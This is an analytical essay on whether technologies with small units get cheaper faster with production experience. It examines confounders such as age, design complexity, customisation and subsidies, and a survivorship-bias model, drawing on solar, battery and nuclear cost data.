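Neither wartime study tests whether production lowers costs faster for smaller products. Both estimate an average effect across products such as bombers, trucks and radios, and that effect could be the same at every size or many times stronger for the smallest items. The 523-product dataset could help answer this question because it covers a wide range of products during a period when demand depended mainly on the war. In peacetime, subsidies also raise demand for reasons other than current cost, but few have covered so many products at once.

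A researcher could let both the learning effect and outside progress vary with unit size:

fall in log cost = (a₀ + a₁ × s) × months + (b₀ + b₁ × s) × growth in log experience + error

Here s is the logarithm of a product's unit size, measured from the average, and months is the time between its two cost records. If b₁ is negative, smaller products learned more from each doubling. If a₁ is negative and b₁ is close to zero, small products became cheaper faster because of outside progress and only appeared to learn more from each doubling.

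Unit cost is in the dataset and could serve as the measure of size, but the early cost is also used to calculate how far cost fell. If the early cost was recorded too high, the product would look both larger and faster to improve, so large products would appear to improve faster. Using the late cost would create the opposite bias. Averaging the logarithms of the early and late costs would largely avoid the problem if both records are equally accurate. Physical weight would be a better measure still, if archives contain it.

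A rough calculation suggests that the test could detect an effect as large as the one in energy. On Sweerts and colleagues' line, the exponent falls by about 0.025 for each tenfold increase in size. If unit costs in the wartime data have a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, the standard error of b₁ would be a little under 0.01, judging by the precision of the published estimates. But the average exponent for these munitions was about a fifth of that for energy technologies. If the effect of size were also a fifth as large, it would be about 0.005 and the test would probably miss it, so a result near zero would be hard to interpret.

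Estimates of pre-war production could also bias the result. The researchers made them for 81 broad categories and applied the same proportion to every product within a category. For fighter aircraft, they assumed that earlier output was 20% of wartime output, for new and old models alike. If more ammunition and other small items were made before the war than the researchers estimated, experience in making them grew proportionally less than the data show, and the analysis would understate how quickly their costs fell with experience. Comparing products within one category, such as light and heavy trucks, would reduce this error but leave a narrower range of sizes.

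The war changed how much factories made of each product, but not the product's size. Even a clearly negative b₁ would therefore show only that costs fell more for small products for a given increase in production, not that small size was the reason. The small products might also have been simpler or newer, and a regression on size alone would attribute the effects of those differences to size.

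## Is small size standing in for age, simplicity or sector?

Small technologies tend to be newer and simpler than large ones, and they have closer ties to the electronics industry. Any of these differences could make their costs fall faster. Simplicity is the strongest alternative explanation, because there is a worked-out theory of its effect and modest differences in complexity would be enough to produce the whole correlation. But small size may itself make costs fall faster by making technologies simpler, in which case the two explanations are compatible. Datasets of about 40 technologies are too small to settle the question.

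### Age and maturity

Under Wright's law, each doubling of cumulative production cuts cost by the same fraction, so the learning rate does not fall with age. It does fall with age if part of the cost cannot fall. Suppose a product costs $100, of which $20 is for raw materials with a fixed price, and the other $80 falls by 20% with each doubling. The first doubling cuts the total cost by 16%. After ten doublings the product costs about $29, and the next doubling cuts that by only 6%.

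Records for hydropower and coal often begin when the technology is already widespread, so they may cover only this late stage. The 10-point difference in the example is larger than the 6-point gap between a 10-kilowatt device and a 100-megawatt plant on Sweerts and colleagues' fitted line, so age could in principle explain the whole trend.

However, a fixed cost can only pull the learning rate towards zero, so it can't explain the negative rates for pumped hydropower and, in some datasets, nuclear power. The technologies' ages also don't correspond neatly to their sizes. Shops were selling electric refrigerators and washing machines by the 1920s, decades before the first nuclear power stations. Practical solar cells and nuclear electricity both date from the mid-1950s, yet their costs have moved in opposite directions in several countries.

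Sweerts and colleagues' data show no clear relationship between learning rate and installed capacity, but this is only weak evidence against maturity as the explanation, because capacity is a poor measure of age. *Can nuclear energy contribute to the energy transition?* (Kleidon and Lesch, 2024) reports that the world had 1 gigawatt of solar panels in 2000 and 1,055 gigawatts at the end of 2023, compared with 374 gigawatts of nuclear power. Judged by capacity, solar power would have gone from much younger than nuclear power to older in 23 years.

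Total capacity also doesn't show how many times the number of units has doubled. If a reactor is 1,000 megawatts and a panel 440 watts, then by 2023 the number of reactors had doubled between eight and nine times since the first one, and the number of panels 31 times. If learning slowed as doublings accumulated, technologies with small units would tend to have lower learning rates than those with large units and the same total capacity, but the observed pattern is the opposite.

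The year a technology first went on sale is a more direct measure of age. *Drivers of technology diffusion speed in countries* (Greene, Gidden and colleagues, 2026) used it to analyze 112 technologies, from canals to vaccines and mobile phones. The paper measured how quickly each technology spread through a country, not how quickly its cost fell. Newer technologies spread faster. On the fitted trend, adoption takes 44 years to rise from 10% to 90% of its eventual level for a technology first sold in 1743, and about 7 years for one first sold in 2011.

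Technologies with expensive units tend to be older. The correlation between unit cost and year of first sale is −0.50. Across the national records, unit cost alone accounts for 7% of the variation in adoption speed, and year of first sale alone accounts for 27%. When these three figures are put into the standard formula for a regression with two explanatory variables, the effect of unit cost falls close to zero. If each technology counts once instead of once per country, about a quarter of the effect remains. The calculation is rough because the three figures come from slightly different samples, but it suggests that small technologies spread quickly largely because they are new.

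The same may not be true of learning rates, because a technology that spreads quickly goes through more doublings each year, but its cost need not fall by more with each doubling. Still, age looks like a stronger alternative explanation to size in these data than in Sweerts and colleagues' comparison with installed capacity.

### How simplicity could speed up learning

McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, proposed a model in which costs fall more slowly when the parts of a technology depend on one another. A technology consists of many components, which can be physical parts or steps in a manufacturing process. Engineers improve it by trial and error:

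1. They pick a component at random.
2. They identify the d components whose costs depend on it, including the component itself.
3. They try a new version, which gives each of those d components a new random cost.
4. They keep the new version only if the total cost of the d components is lower.

Suppose a component's new cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and each component currently costs 0.1. A change that affects only one component lowers its cost one time in 10. If a change affects two, it lowers their combined cost only when the new costs add up to less than 0.2, which happens one time in 50. The table shows how quickly success becomes rarer as d rises.

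| Components affected by each change (d) | Attempts per success at a cost of 0.1 | Attempts per success at a cost of 0.05 | Long-run learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 50% |
| 2 | 50 | 200 | 29% |
| 3 | 222 | 1,778 | 21% |
| 4 | 938 | 15,000 | 16% |
| 6 | 15,400 | 988,000 | 11% |

Each time costs halve, success becomes 2^d times rarer. A successful change cuts cost by about the same percentage at every stage, so each further halving takes 2^d times as many attempts as the one before. Cost therefore falls in proportion to the number of attempts raised to the power −1/d. If attempts grow in line with production, this is Wright's law. The general formula for its exponent is

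b = 1 / (γ × d)

where γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single component, and equals 1 in the example.

On Sweerts and colleagues' trend line, a 10-kilowatt device has a learning rate of 17% and a 100-megawatt plant has a rate of 11%. With γ = 1, these rates correspond to d values of about 3.7 and about 6. The model could therefore reproduce the trend if changing one part of the plant affected about two more parts than changing one part of the device, a difference small enough to be plausible.

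In the model, the long-run learning rate depends on the links between components, not on their number. A solar farm with millions of components can have a high rate if engineers can change one without disturbing the rest. But costs fall slowly at first, and this early stage lasts longer when there are more components. A technology with many components and only a few hundred completed units may still be in that stage, so a low measured rate could reflect a lack of experience as well as a complex design.

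In most real designs, some components have many links and others have few. A component can become cheaper through a change to itself or to any other component that affects it, so its progress depends on the easiest of these changes. The component that is hardest to improve even by its easiest route, which McNerney and colleagues call a bottleneck, sets the long-run rate at which the whole technology gets cheaper. When a single bottleneck dominates the cost, the cost falls in rare, large steps. An engineer could raise the learning rate by redesigning the bottleneck, without making the unit smaller.

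The model is hard to apply across a mixed group of technologies because d depends on how finely each design is divided into components. An engineer who treats a car's electrical system as one component will count different links from one who lists every wire and switch. Jessika Trancik, who helped create the model, told MIT News that the method was most useful for comparing technologies with similar components but different design complexity, such as two kinds of solar cell. It is much less suited to comparing refrigerators with reactors.

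Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions*, tested whether technologies improve faster when their components interact less. They studied 27 technologies, using patents to estimate how strongly the components interact. For each technology, they took the 100 most-cited patents and counted six words that tend to appear when inventors describe one part causing trouble for another, such as "prevent", "overcome" and "undesirable". Technologies whose patents contained fewer of these words tended to improve faster. The correlation between the annual rate of improvement and the inverse of the word count was 0.56, so the inverse count accounts for about 31% of the variation in improvement rates.

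That is similar to the share of learning rates that unit size accounts for, but the word count is a crude measure. MRI scanners have one of the lowest counts, which would put them among the simplest technologies in the sample. Yet elsewhere in the paper, Basnet and Magee list MRI machines with jet engines and aircraft as complex products whose internal links would be very expensive to map. Either MRI scanners are simpler than they look, or counting six words misses much of their complexity. The study also measures improvement per year, which depends on both how fast production grows and how much producers learn from each doubling of production.

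### Customisation

Malhotra and Schmidt (2020), in *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation*, add a second property to design complexity, the extent to which producers must adapt a technology to each place or customer. They used the two properties to explain differences in learning rates among 12 low-carbon technologies. Each property has three levels, which gives a grid of nine boxes:

| Level | Design complexity | Need for customisation |
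|---|---|---|
| Low | Simple: solar panels, LED lamps | Standardised: solar panels |
| Middle | Design-intensive: cars, wind turbines | Mass-customised: rooftop solar systems |
| High | Complex: nuclear and combined-cycle gas plants | Customised: building retrofits, biomass plants |

They expect the fastest learning from technologies that are both simple and standardised, and the slowest from any that are highly complex or highly customised. Engineers can't fully simulate a complex plant or test it in a laboratory (IIT Delhi, *New study highlights the role of international coordination in promoting innovation*, 2020), so they have to refine the design by building and operating it. With customised technologies, much of what they learn on one project is of little use on the next. For example, a biomass plant designed for one fuel may not suit another.

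Malhotra and Schmidt's predictions for solar panels and nuclear plants match those based on unit size, so comparing these two technologies, as people most often do, doesn't show which explanation is right. The predictions differ for building retrofits. Insulating one house costs little compared with building a power plant, so by unit cost retrofits should have a high learning rate. Malhotra and Schmidt expect a low one because every old building is different. Reliable learning rates for retrofits would therefore be a good test of the two explanations.

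Rooftop solar provides a weak test. Sweerts and colleagues' line implies a learning rate about 2 percentage points lower for a 7.2-kilowatt home array than for a single panel. Healey's estimates for the two differ by 5 points. The gap could be larger because fitting arrays to individual roofs slows learning, but the estimates also cover different places.

Geothermal power doesn't fit either explanation well. Its plants are fairly large, and engineers must adapt each one to the local geology, yet its measured learning rate is very high. Slow market growth probably accounts for much of that high rate.

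Customisation can also lower the worldwide learning rate even when each country learns at a normal rate. Suppose one country builds ten reactors and gets better at it, then a second country builds ten to its own design and repeats the early mistakes. The total number of reactors built has doubled, but the second country's cost no less than the first country's did. Malhotra and Schmidt warn that global rates for complex and customised technologies may be much lower than local experience suggests.

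*The structure of technological learning* describes a similar split between competing designs of electrolyser, which differ so much in materials and manufacturing that experience with one may help little with another. If four designs share the market equally and nothing learned from one applies to the others, each goes through two fewer doublings than a single design would have. At a learning rate of 20%, each then costs 56% more than the single design would. The learning rate stays the same while market shares are stable, and falls only if the industry splits further as it grows.

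Standardisation is probably not enough to make a technology as complex as a reactor cheaper. Malhotra told Roberts, in *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?*, that the continuous national programmes in France and South Korea had achieved some cost reductions. But Kleidon and Lesch report that the cost per kilowatt of French reactors almost doubled over the programme, which fits the negative French learning rate in Samadi's review.

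Simple products do not always become cheaper quickly. Schmidt told Roberts that high learning rates seem to require some complexity in the manufacturing process. His example was a stone axe, which takes perhaps five steps to make and leaves little to improve. A solar panel is also a simple product, but factories make it in hundreds of steps, and most of the innovation has been in those steps. McNerney and colleagues' model does not capture this, because costs in the model can keep falling towards zero and a product with a single component has the highest learning rate.

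The grid's main weakness is that Malhotra and Schmidt placed the technologies by judgement after reviewing their learning rates. With 12 technologies and nine boxes, it is easy to find an arrangement that fits. They acknowledge that researchers still need a systematic and replicable way to measure both properties. A technology's position can also change as a result of learning. Malhotra's example is wind turbines, which began with many local designs and later converged on shared platforms. Classifying turbines as they are today would partly treat a result of learning as a cause of it.

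Greene and colleagues classified a much larger set of technologies in the same way and compared how quickly they were adopted. Simple technologies took a median of about 23 years to go from 10% to 90% of eventual adoption, and complex ones took about 37. The median was about 23 years for standardised technologies and about 40 for customised ones. Mass-customised technologies had the same median as standardised ones. These results support Malhotra and Schmidt's ordering at the extremes, but none of the five main regressions includes both complexity and unit cost, so we cannot tell from them which matters more.

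### Progress borrowed from other industries

Small technologies may simply have more outside progress, because other industries improve the parts and materials that go into them.

Small products use technology from industries that are among the fastest to improve. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) used patents to estimate improvement rates for a wide range of technologies, and found that most of the fastest-improving ones were based on software. *Technological progress at national level*, an analysis of 27 technologies, found that adoption has also accelerated most in information technology. Many of the newest technologies are digital, so sector is hard to separate from age.

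Electronics might also improve faster than power equipment for a physical reason. Basnet and Magee summarise an argument by the engineer Daniel Whitney, who compared computer chips with machines such as engines. Chips process information at very low power, so designers can arrange the components to have almost no effect on one another. An engine has to pass large amounts of power efficiently from one part to the next, so the design of each part depends on its neighbours. High power also produces heat, vibration and other side effects on a similar scale, and designers spend much of their time controlling them. To save weight, they often give one part several jobs, which makes the parts more dependent on one another.

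If Whitney is right, a unit's capacity in megawatts may matter because it measures how much power engineers have to control, whatever the unit costs. That would be a reason to measure size by capacity rather than price. Sector and simplicity would also be partly the same explanation, since electronics would improve quickly because its components interact so little.

Sector alone does not explain the differences in adoption. In Greene and colleagues' data, the median time to go from 10% to 90% of eventual adoption is 17 years for digital technologies and 55 for infrastructure, as one would expect. But energy supply technologies also take only 17 years, while appliances take 34, even though Sweerts and colleagues found much higher learning rates for technologies that use energy than for those that supply it. Technologies with fast adoption do not always have fast learning, so evidence about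 one is only a rough guide to the other.

The same data give mixed evidence on whether small technologies do well just because they are consumer goods. Individuals adopted technologies faster than firms did, but more slowly when Greene and colleagues compared technologies of similar unit cost. This suggests that consumer goods spread quickly because they are cheap. Among technologies adopted mainly by firms, however, cheaper ones did not spread any faster. That weakens the case for applying a pattern based partly on household goods to an energy company's choice between large and small equipment.

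### Confounder or step on the causal path?

Researchers normally control for a rival explanation by comparing technologies that differ in size but are alike in that respect. This is the right approach for a confounder, a third factor that influences both unit size and cost decline. If the electronics industry makes products both small and quick to improve, comparing small and large products within electronics removes the distortion.

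Controlling for a factor is a mistake when it is a step on the causal path from size to learning. Suppose shrinking a machine reduces the number of links between its parts, and having fewer links speeds up learning. Technologies with the same number of links would then have the same learning rate whatever their size, so a regression that included both size and links would show no effect of size. Shrinking the machine would still speed up learning, because it would reduce the number of links.

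Now suppose that simple designs are easier to make small, but that shrinking a complex machine leaves all the links between its parts in place. The regression would again find no effect of size, but in this case shrinking the machine really wouldn't make it get cheaper faster. Because the same data fit both cases, telling them apart requires engineering evidence on whether shrinking the machine simplifies it.

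| Factor | Can shrinking a unit change it? | Control for it when estimating the effect of size? |
|---|---|---|
| Year of first sale | No | Yes |
| Industries it borrows progress from | Sometimes, if standard parts then fit | Usually |
| Links between parts | Depends on the design | Report results with and without |
| Need for customisation | Depends on the site and the rules | Report results with and without |
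| Working life | Probably | Report results with and without |
| Number of units made for a given capacity | Yes | No |

Repetition is the clearest example of a step through which small unit size could make costs fall faster. Small units may get cheaper faster because a given capacity requires more of them. But technologies with the same total capacity and the same number of units also have the same average unit size, so comparing them can't show the effect of size.

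A forecaster who only wants to predict a learning rate does not need to make this distinction. If the number of links between parts predicts learning better than size does, the forecaster should use the links, whether or not small size causes them. But anyone can look up a technology's size, while researchers still disagree about how to measure complexity. Schmidt told Roberts that the grid could not distinguish a 12% learning rate from a 15% one, but could distinguish 10% or 12% from 20% or 25%. He used it to criticise forecasts for machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, since many of those forecasts had simply assumed the learning rate of solar panels.

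### Why forty technologies are too few

The energy datasets are too small to adjust even for the factors that a researcher should control for. In Wilson and colleagues' data, unit cost is closely tied to both working life (R-squared = 0.80) and number of parts (0.77, among technologies that use energy). Long-lived, cheap technologies and simple, expensive ones are therefore rare, but a regression needs such cases to separate the factors.

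When one explanatory variable accounts for a share R² of the variation in another, including both multiplies the standard error of each estimate by

1 / √(1 − R²)

If size and working life are correlated with an R² of 0.80, as in Wilson and colleagues' data, including both in a regression widens the margin of error on the effect of size by a factor of about 2.2. Had Sweerts and colleagues added working life to their regression, and had it been as closely tied to size in their data, the margin of error on their slope of 1.5 percentage points would have grown from about 1 point to about 2. They would then probably have found no significant effect of size, even if size caused the whole trend. They would have needed roughly 150 technologies, instead of 41, for an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

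Part counts may also be the wrong measure of complexity. If McNerney and colleagues are right, the links between parts determine the long-run learning rate. Controlling for the number of parts would then still leave most of the effect of complexity in the estimated effect of size.

Data from beyond the energy sector would help separate the effect of unit size from that of working life. Across the wider range of technologies that Greene and colleagues studied, unit cost is less closely correlated with working life (r = 0.63, R² = 0.40). They also measured unit cost in each technology's first year, so later learning could not affect it. With about 80 such technologies, a regression that included working life and year of first sale would have close to a 90% chance of detecting a size effect as large as the one in Sweerts and colleagues' data.

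Even their fullest models explain less than a third of the variation in the speed of adoption, so other influences would remain. The larger obstacle is that their dataset records how widely people adopted each technology but not its cost. A researcher would need to add decades of consistent prices for things as different as washing machines, vaccines and oil pipelines.

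## Do subsidies and missing failures produce the pattern?

Governments paid people to buy solar panels, and companies to make them, while panel costs were falling, so some of the decline that analysts attribute to experience may come from public money. Subsidies probably raised the measured learning rates of solar panels and batteries, but governments supported large technologies heavily too, so subsidies alone are unlikely to explain the correlation with unit size. Small products that fail tend to leave no price records, so the small technologies in a dataset may be mostly the successful ones. These missing failures could produce the whole gap in average learning rates between small and large technologies, but only if learning rates vary much more among the small ones.

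### How support changes a learning rate

A subsidy that increases production need not change the learning rate. If a government pays households to install solar panels, the industry grows faster and moves down the same learning curve sooner. The extra growth can even lower the measured rate, because it spreads any cost reductions from outside the industry over more doublings of cumulative production.

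Support that lowers prices without lowering costs does inflate the measured learning rate. Cheap loans, free land and tax breaks let a manufacturer sell panels for less than they really cost to make, and an analyst who tracks prices counts the resulting price drop as learning. If the true rate is 10% and subsidies rise from nothing to a quarter of production cost over three doublings, the measured rate is 18%. As with shrinking profit margins, the error is smaller over a longer record. Using costs from company accounts only partly corrects it, because subsidised land and loans lower those costs too.

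Public research also inflates the estimated learning rate. It lowers costs independently of production, but if output is growing at the same time, the savings appear in the learning curve as an effect of production.

### What made solar panels cheaper

Solar panels had all of this support, and researchers have studied their costs in unusual detail. *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) breaks down the fall in production cost from $29.07 per watt in 1980 to $1.08 in 2012, in 2015 dollars. It treats the cost per watt as the sum of silicon, other materials and factory costs, each of which depends on measurable quantities such as the thickness of the silicon wafers.

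To divide the decline among changes that happened together, they expressed each change as a ratio and multiplied its natural logarithm by an average of the costs it affected. For example, the share of sunlight that a panel converts into electricity (its efficiency) rose from 8% to 13% between 1980 and 2001. The natural logarithm of 13/8 is 0.49, and the costs affected averaged about $12.30 per watt, so higher efficiency accounted for about $6 of the $25 decline.

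| Cause | Share of decline, 1980–2001 | Share of decline, 2001–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher efficiency | 24% | 12% |
| Cheaper materials other than silicon | 22% | 14% |
| Cheaper silicon | 18% | 3% |
| Thinner wafers and less wasted silicon | 15% | 8% |
| Larger wafers | 11% | 16% |
| Larger factories | 8% | 36% |
| Fewer rejects | 7% | 7% |
| Other changes in factory costs | −5% | 4% |

Kavlak and colleagues attribute the gains in efficiency, wafer size and silicon use mainly to research. Together these gains account for half of the decline before 2001 and a little over a third afterwards. The fall in rejects, which accounts for only 7%, they attribute mainly to learning by doing, meaning small improvements from routine production. Larger factories became the main cause after 2001, as the typical plant grew from 13 to 1,000 megawatts of panels a year.

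An earlier study, *Technical Change in Photovoltaics and the Applicability of the Learning Curve Model* (Nemet, 2005), attributes 43% of the cost decline between 1980 and 2001 to larger factories, compared with 8% in the table. Nemet assumed that all costs fell as factories grew, whereas Kavlak and colleagues assumed this only for labour, electricity, maintenance and equipment. The shares therefore depend heavily on the model, but both studies attribute little of the decline to learning by doing.

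Nemet's account of where the improvements came from supports that conclusion. University and government programmes, which had made almost no panels, produced ten of the 16 advances in cell efficiency after 1980. Silicon became cheaper because of progress in the chip industry, while solar manufacturers bought less than 15% of the purified supply. Nemet (2012) adds in *Solar Photovoltaics* that almost all of the 20 most important improvements date from the decade after the mid-1970s, and that most came from the United States, which invested over a billion dollars in solar research in that period.

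Government demand also distorted the start of the price record. In 1974, satellites accounted for 96% of the market, and their solar panels cost 2.5 times as much per watt as panels for use on the ground. Satellite panels had to last 20 years without maintenance, and space agencies were probably willing to pay more. By 1979, ground use had grown to 64% of the market. Nemet estimates that this shift explains about $22 of the $49 fall in the average price per watt between 1975 and 1979. A learning rate based on prices since the mid-1970s therefore includes a large early decline that came from a change of product and customer.

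In a rough calculation, removing the contribution of government-funded research would lower the learning rate for solar panels from 23% to about 18%. This uses Kavlak and colleagues' assumption that private companies did half of the research, and assumes that governments paid for the other half. Removing the effect of cheaper silicon as well would lower the rate to about 16%. Sweerts and colleagues' fitted line gives 19% for a 440-watt panel, so solar would go from somewhat above the trend to somewhat below it.

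However, solar is only one of the 41 technologies. Lowering its learning rate from 23% to 16% would make the slope of learning rate against unit size only about 3% shallower. Research support could produce the trend only if it raised the learning rates of many small technologies by more than it raised those of large ones.

Larger factories and private research also needed customers, and subsidies brought in many of them. Kavlak and colleagues attribute all the savings from factory scale and learning by doing, and half of those from research, to policies that expanded the market. This overstates the policies' effect if companies would have built some of the factories or done some of the research anyway. To find out what would have happened without support, researchers need to compare places, firms or periods that received different amounts of it.

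### Did subsidies cause the costs to fall?

Germany, Japan and other countries supported solar power with feed-in tariffs, which guarantee owners of solar panels a fixed price for the electricity they generate, usually far above the market price. These payments clearly affected demand. When Germany cut its tariff in 2012, panel sales fell even though panels were getting cheaper.

Gerarden (2022), in *Demanding Innovation*, estimated how such subsidies affected technology as well as sales. He modelled 15 manufacturers with about 70% of the market for conventional panels between 2010 and 2015. He could not observe their production costs, so he inferred them from prices and market shares, and he measured innovation by the efficiency of each firm's panels. In the model without subsidies, the world installed 51% less solar capacity if manufacturers innovated as much as they really did, and 78%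 less if they could innovate less in response to the smaller market.

Subsidies for buyers therefore appear to have caused some of the technical progress. In the model, German subsidies induced innovation that led to extra installations, 86% of them outside Germany. But higher efficiency, the kind of innovation the model includes, explains only between 3% and 32% of the decline in production costs over those years, depending on how the regression treats silicon prices and other changes over time.

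China mainly supported manufacturers at first. According to IGCC's *How Solar Developed from the Bottom Up in China*, local governments backed solar factories that exported most of their output until the 2009 financial crisis. In *Ray of Hope?*, Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues (2026) used differences between Chinese cities to measure the effects of this support. They read solar regulations and identified 78 subsidy policies in 43 of 358 cities. They then compared each group of cities that introduced subsidies in the same year with cities that never did, weighted to match the group's earlier trend as closely as possible.

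Subsidies raised solar firms' patenting by about 64%, or 8.4 patents a year in an average city, and the increase lasted at least 13 years. Production subsidies more than doubled patenting. Subsidies for installing panels had a small, statistically insignificant effect. The last result does not conflict with Gerarden's results, because a city that pays its residents to install panels may be creating business for a factory in another city or country, and a comparison between cities would miss that.

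Banares-Sanchez and colleagues then used an economic model to extend the city results to the whole industry, and estimate that the policies account for about half of the fall in panel prices. This figure is less certain than the city comparison because it depends on assumptions about trade between cities and how knowledge spreads. The study also can't separate the effects of research support from those of learning through production. Every city that subsidised innovation also subsidised production, and production subsidies increased patents for the kind of process improvements that come from manufacturing experience.

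The price record from these years is consistent with an inflated learning rate. Panel prices fell by 91% between 2004 and 2019 while installed capacity grew 173-fold, which implies a learning rate of about 28%, compared with roughly 20% in older studies that start in the 1970s. Larger factories or temporary overcapacity, which pushed prices below the full cost of production for several years, could also explain the higher rate.

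### Batteries under the same test

In *Drive Down the Cost*, Barwick, Kwon and colleagues (2025) estimated a learning rate for electric vehicle batteries from 2013 to 2020 after removing some of these distortions. To rule out reverse causation, they used subsidies for car buyers as a source of additional battery orders. A battery maker whose customers happened to sell cars in countries with generous subsidies gained experience faster than one whose customers sold elsewhere. The method works if governments did not raise their subsidies because those battery makers' costs were about to fall.

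| Factors in the regression | Learning rate |
|---|---|
| Experience and vehicle features | 13% |
| Also industry-wide progress over time | 9% |
| Also factory size and experience in assembling cars | 7.5% |

A later revision by Barwick and colleagues raises the final estimate to 9.2%. Studies that compare average battery prices with total production report 20% to 28%. The gap suggests that much of the measured rate comes from factors other than a supplier's own experience, but it overstates how much the older estimates should be lowered. Barwick and colleagues measured each company's experience, while the older studies measured the whole industry's. If companies learn from their competitors, that learning also results from production, but it may appear in the regression as industry-wide progress. Barwick and colleagues could not estimate learning across countries because worldwide production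 rose too smoothly with time.

The correlation with unit size would weaken if similar corrections reduced the learning rates of small technologies but not large ones. Barwick and colleagues list results from other economic studies of learning, which do not show higher rates for smaller products.

| Product | Period | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Liberty ships | Second World War | 20% |
| Aircraft | 1970–1984 | about 30% |
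| Wind turbines | 2000–2019 | 14% to 29% |
| Electric-vehicle batteries | 2013–2020 | 7.5% |
| Semiconductors | 1974–1992 | 20% |
| Semiconductors | 2004–2015 | 5% to 8% |

Aircraft have the highest rate, and batteries and recent semiconductors have the two lowest. This is the reverse of the pattern in energy technologies. The evidence is weak because the table covers only five kinds of product and the studies differ in what they measure and which other influences they remove. The two semiconductor estimates, from different periods, are more than ten points apart. Still, if small size makes production experience more valuable, the pattern should also appear in studies designed to isolate experience, and in this small group it does not.

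### Did support follow falling costs?

Governments may have supported small technologies because those technologies were already getting cheaper. China's later solar policy fits this explanation. IGCC describes how European governments cut their subsidies after the financial crisis, and China's central government then created a domestic market to save its solar industry, which had become large. A rescue would have been less likely if solar manufacturing had been small and expensive.

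The early history of solar power does not fit so well. Nemet reports that worldwide public spending on solar research peaked in 1980, at $370 million. Panels were still far too expensive for ordinary electricity supply, and governments were responding to the oil crises of the 1970s. Their support came before solar had a large market and before most of the cost reduction.

If governments subsidize technologies whose costs are already falling rapidly, something other than those subsidies must have started the decline. The subsidies may then widen the gap between these technologies and others, by paying for more research or by letting manufacturers sell below cost.

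A more serious problem for this explanation is that governments also supported large technologies. They financed the early development of nuclear reactors, limited operators' liability for accidents and, in France and elsewhere, owned the utilities that ordered reactors. Reactor costs rose anyway in several countries. Governments also paid for many of the world's large dams. In the United States, solar power received one-third of federal electricity subsidies in 2013, or $5.3 billion, according to Gerarden. That is a large share for a technology that supplied very little electricity at the time, but the figure covers only one year, late in solar power's development.

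Research funding and purchase subsidies of the same size affect the learning rate differently, so total spending is also the wrong comparison. A fair test would record research, manufacturing and purchase support for each technology each year, and compare the resulting cost reductions with the growth of its output. Research support would explain the trend only if it was larger, relative to output growth, for technologies with small units.

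### How technologies enter the datasets

Subsidies also affect which technologies last long enough for anyone to measure their learning rate. The Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database gathers cost and production histories from earlier publications, and Sweerts and colleagues relied on peer-reviewed studies. In both cases, a technology can appear only if someone recorded and published its costs.

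Requiring a minimum number of years of data excludes more failures. In their forecasting test, Lafond and colleagues used six annual observations to estimate each trend and at least one more to check the forecast, so a product withdrawn after four years couldn't be included. Standards that improve the quality of learning rates can exclude even more failures. For the top grade in Thomassen and colleagues' review, production must have grown about 200-fold, and few failed products grow that much.

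Large projects leave better records, whether they succeed or fail. They need permits, loans and often public money, so auditors and regulators document their costs. A failed consumer product may leave only an old catalogue and some private sales figures. Flyvbjerg and colleagues took their cost data from project owners' accounts, official reports and academic research. Their dataset contains 196 nuclear projects and 300 hydroelectric dams, but only 41 solar farms, far fewer than developers in the United States alone now open in a year.

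Market surveys have a similar bias, because consultants compile them for products where enough customers are likely to buy the data. Many small products never had a survey. Solar panels had at least two long-running price surveys, but Nemet found that one gave a learning rate of 26% and the other 17%.

### A gap from missing failures

A simple example shows how missing records could create the whole pattern. Suppose true learning rates have a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 8 percentage points for both small and large technologies. Every large technology leaves a record, but small technologies with learning rates below 8% lose their customers and disappear from the data.

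About 40% of the small technologies disappear. If learning rates follow a normal distribution, the mean of those that remain is

10 + 8 × (0.387 / 0.599) = 15.2%

Here 0.387 is the height of the standard normal curve at the cut-off, which is a quarter of a standard deviation below the mean, and 0.599 is the share of technologies above it. The recorded mean for large technologies is still 10%, so a gap of about 5 percentage points appears even though size has no effect on learning. That is close to the 6-point gap between a small device and a large plant on Sweerts and colleagues' fitted line.

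The gap depends on how many of the slow small technologies go unrecorded. If half of them leave records, the gap shrinks to about 2 points. It also depends on why products fail. If they disappear because of poor marketing or safety problems unrelated to how quickly their costs fall, the recorded mean doesn't change.

The example matches the average gap but not the spread of learning rates. Only 11% of its small technologies have learning rates above 20%. Removing the slow technologies raises that share to 18%, but it doesn't add any fast ones. In Sweerts and colleagues' data, eight of the 18 demand technologies, which are mostly small, have rates above 20%. If the true share were 18%, a sample of 18 would contain eight or more less than one time in 100.

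The example also implies that recorded learning rates should vary less among small technologies, with a standard deviation of about 5 points instead of 8. The confidence intervals that Sweerts and colleagues report imply the opposite, with a standard deviation of about 10 points for demand technologies and 6 for supply technologies.

Missing failures could still explain the data if small technologies varied much more to begin with. If their true mean is again 10% but the standard deviation is 15 points, dropping the technologies below 8% leaves a mean of about 21%, a standard deviation of 9 points and 46% of technologies above 20%. All three figures are close to those for the demand category. A wide spread is plausible, because companies can try unusual designs more cheaply when each unit is small. But a spread this wide would mean that about a quarter of small technologies become more expensive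 as production grows, and that almost half are missing from the data.

### Are there enough missing failures?

Thin-film solar panels, made from a thin layer of semiconductor instead of sliced silicon wafers, are one small technology that stalled. Nemet notes that thin-film silicon reached about 20% of world production in the early 1990s and then fell below 10%. He left it out of his cost analysis. Kavlak and colleagues also studied only conventional silicon panels, partly because of their long history and dominant market share. These are good reasons to choose a case study, but choosing this way concentrates research on the designs that won.

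The cost of thin-film panels may not have fallen slowly, though. ITIF's *The Impact of China's Production Surge on Innovation* (2020) argues that subsidised Chinese output undermined promising alternatives to conventional panels. If an alternative failed because its rival was already cheaper, even though its own costs were falling quickly, leaving it out of the data would not raise the average learning rate of small technologies. Missing failures could explain the pattern only if many small products disappeared because their costs fell slowly or rose.

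The records of large technologies give the explanation some support. Nuclear power and sulphur-removal equipment have the lowest learning rates in Wilson and colleagues' plots. Buyers kept ordering both as costs rose, because governments backed reactors and pollution rules required the sulphur equipment. If a household appliance became 17% more expensive with each doubling of production, as French reactors did, most customers would stop buying it, and production would probably never double enough times for anyone to publish a learning rate.

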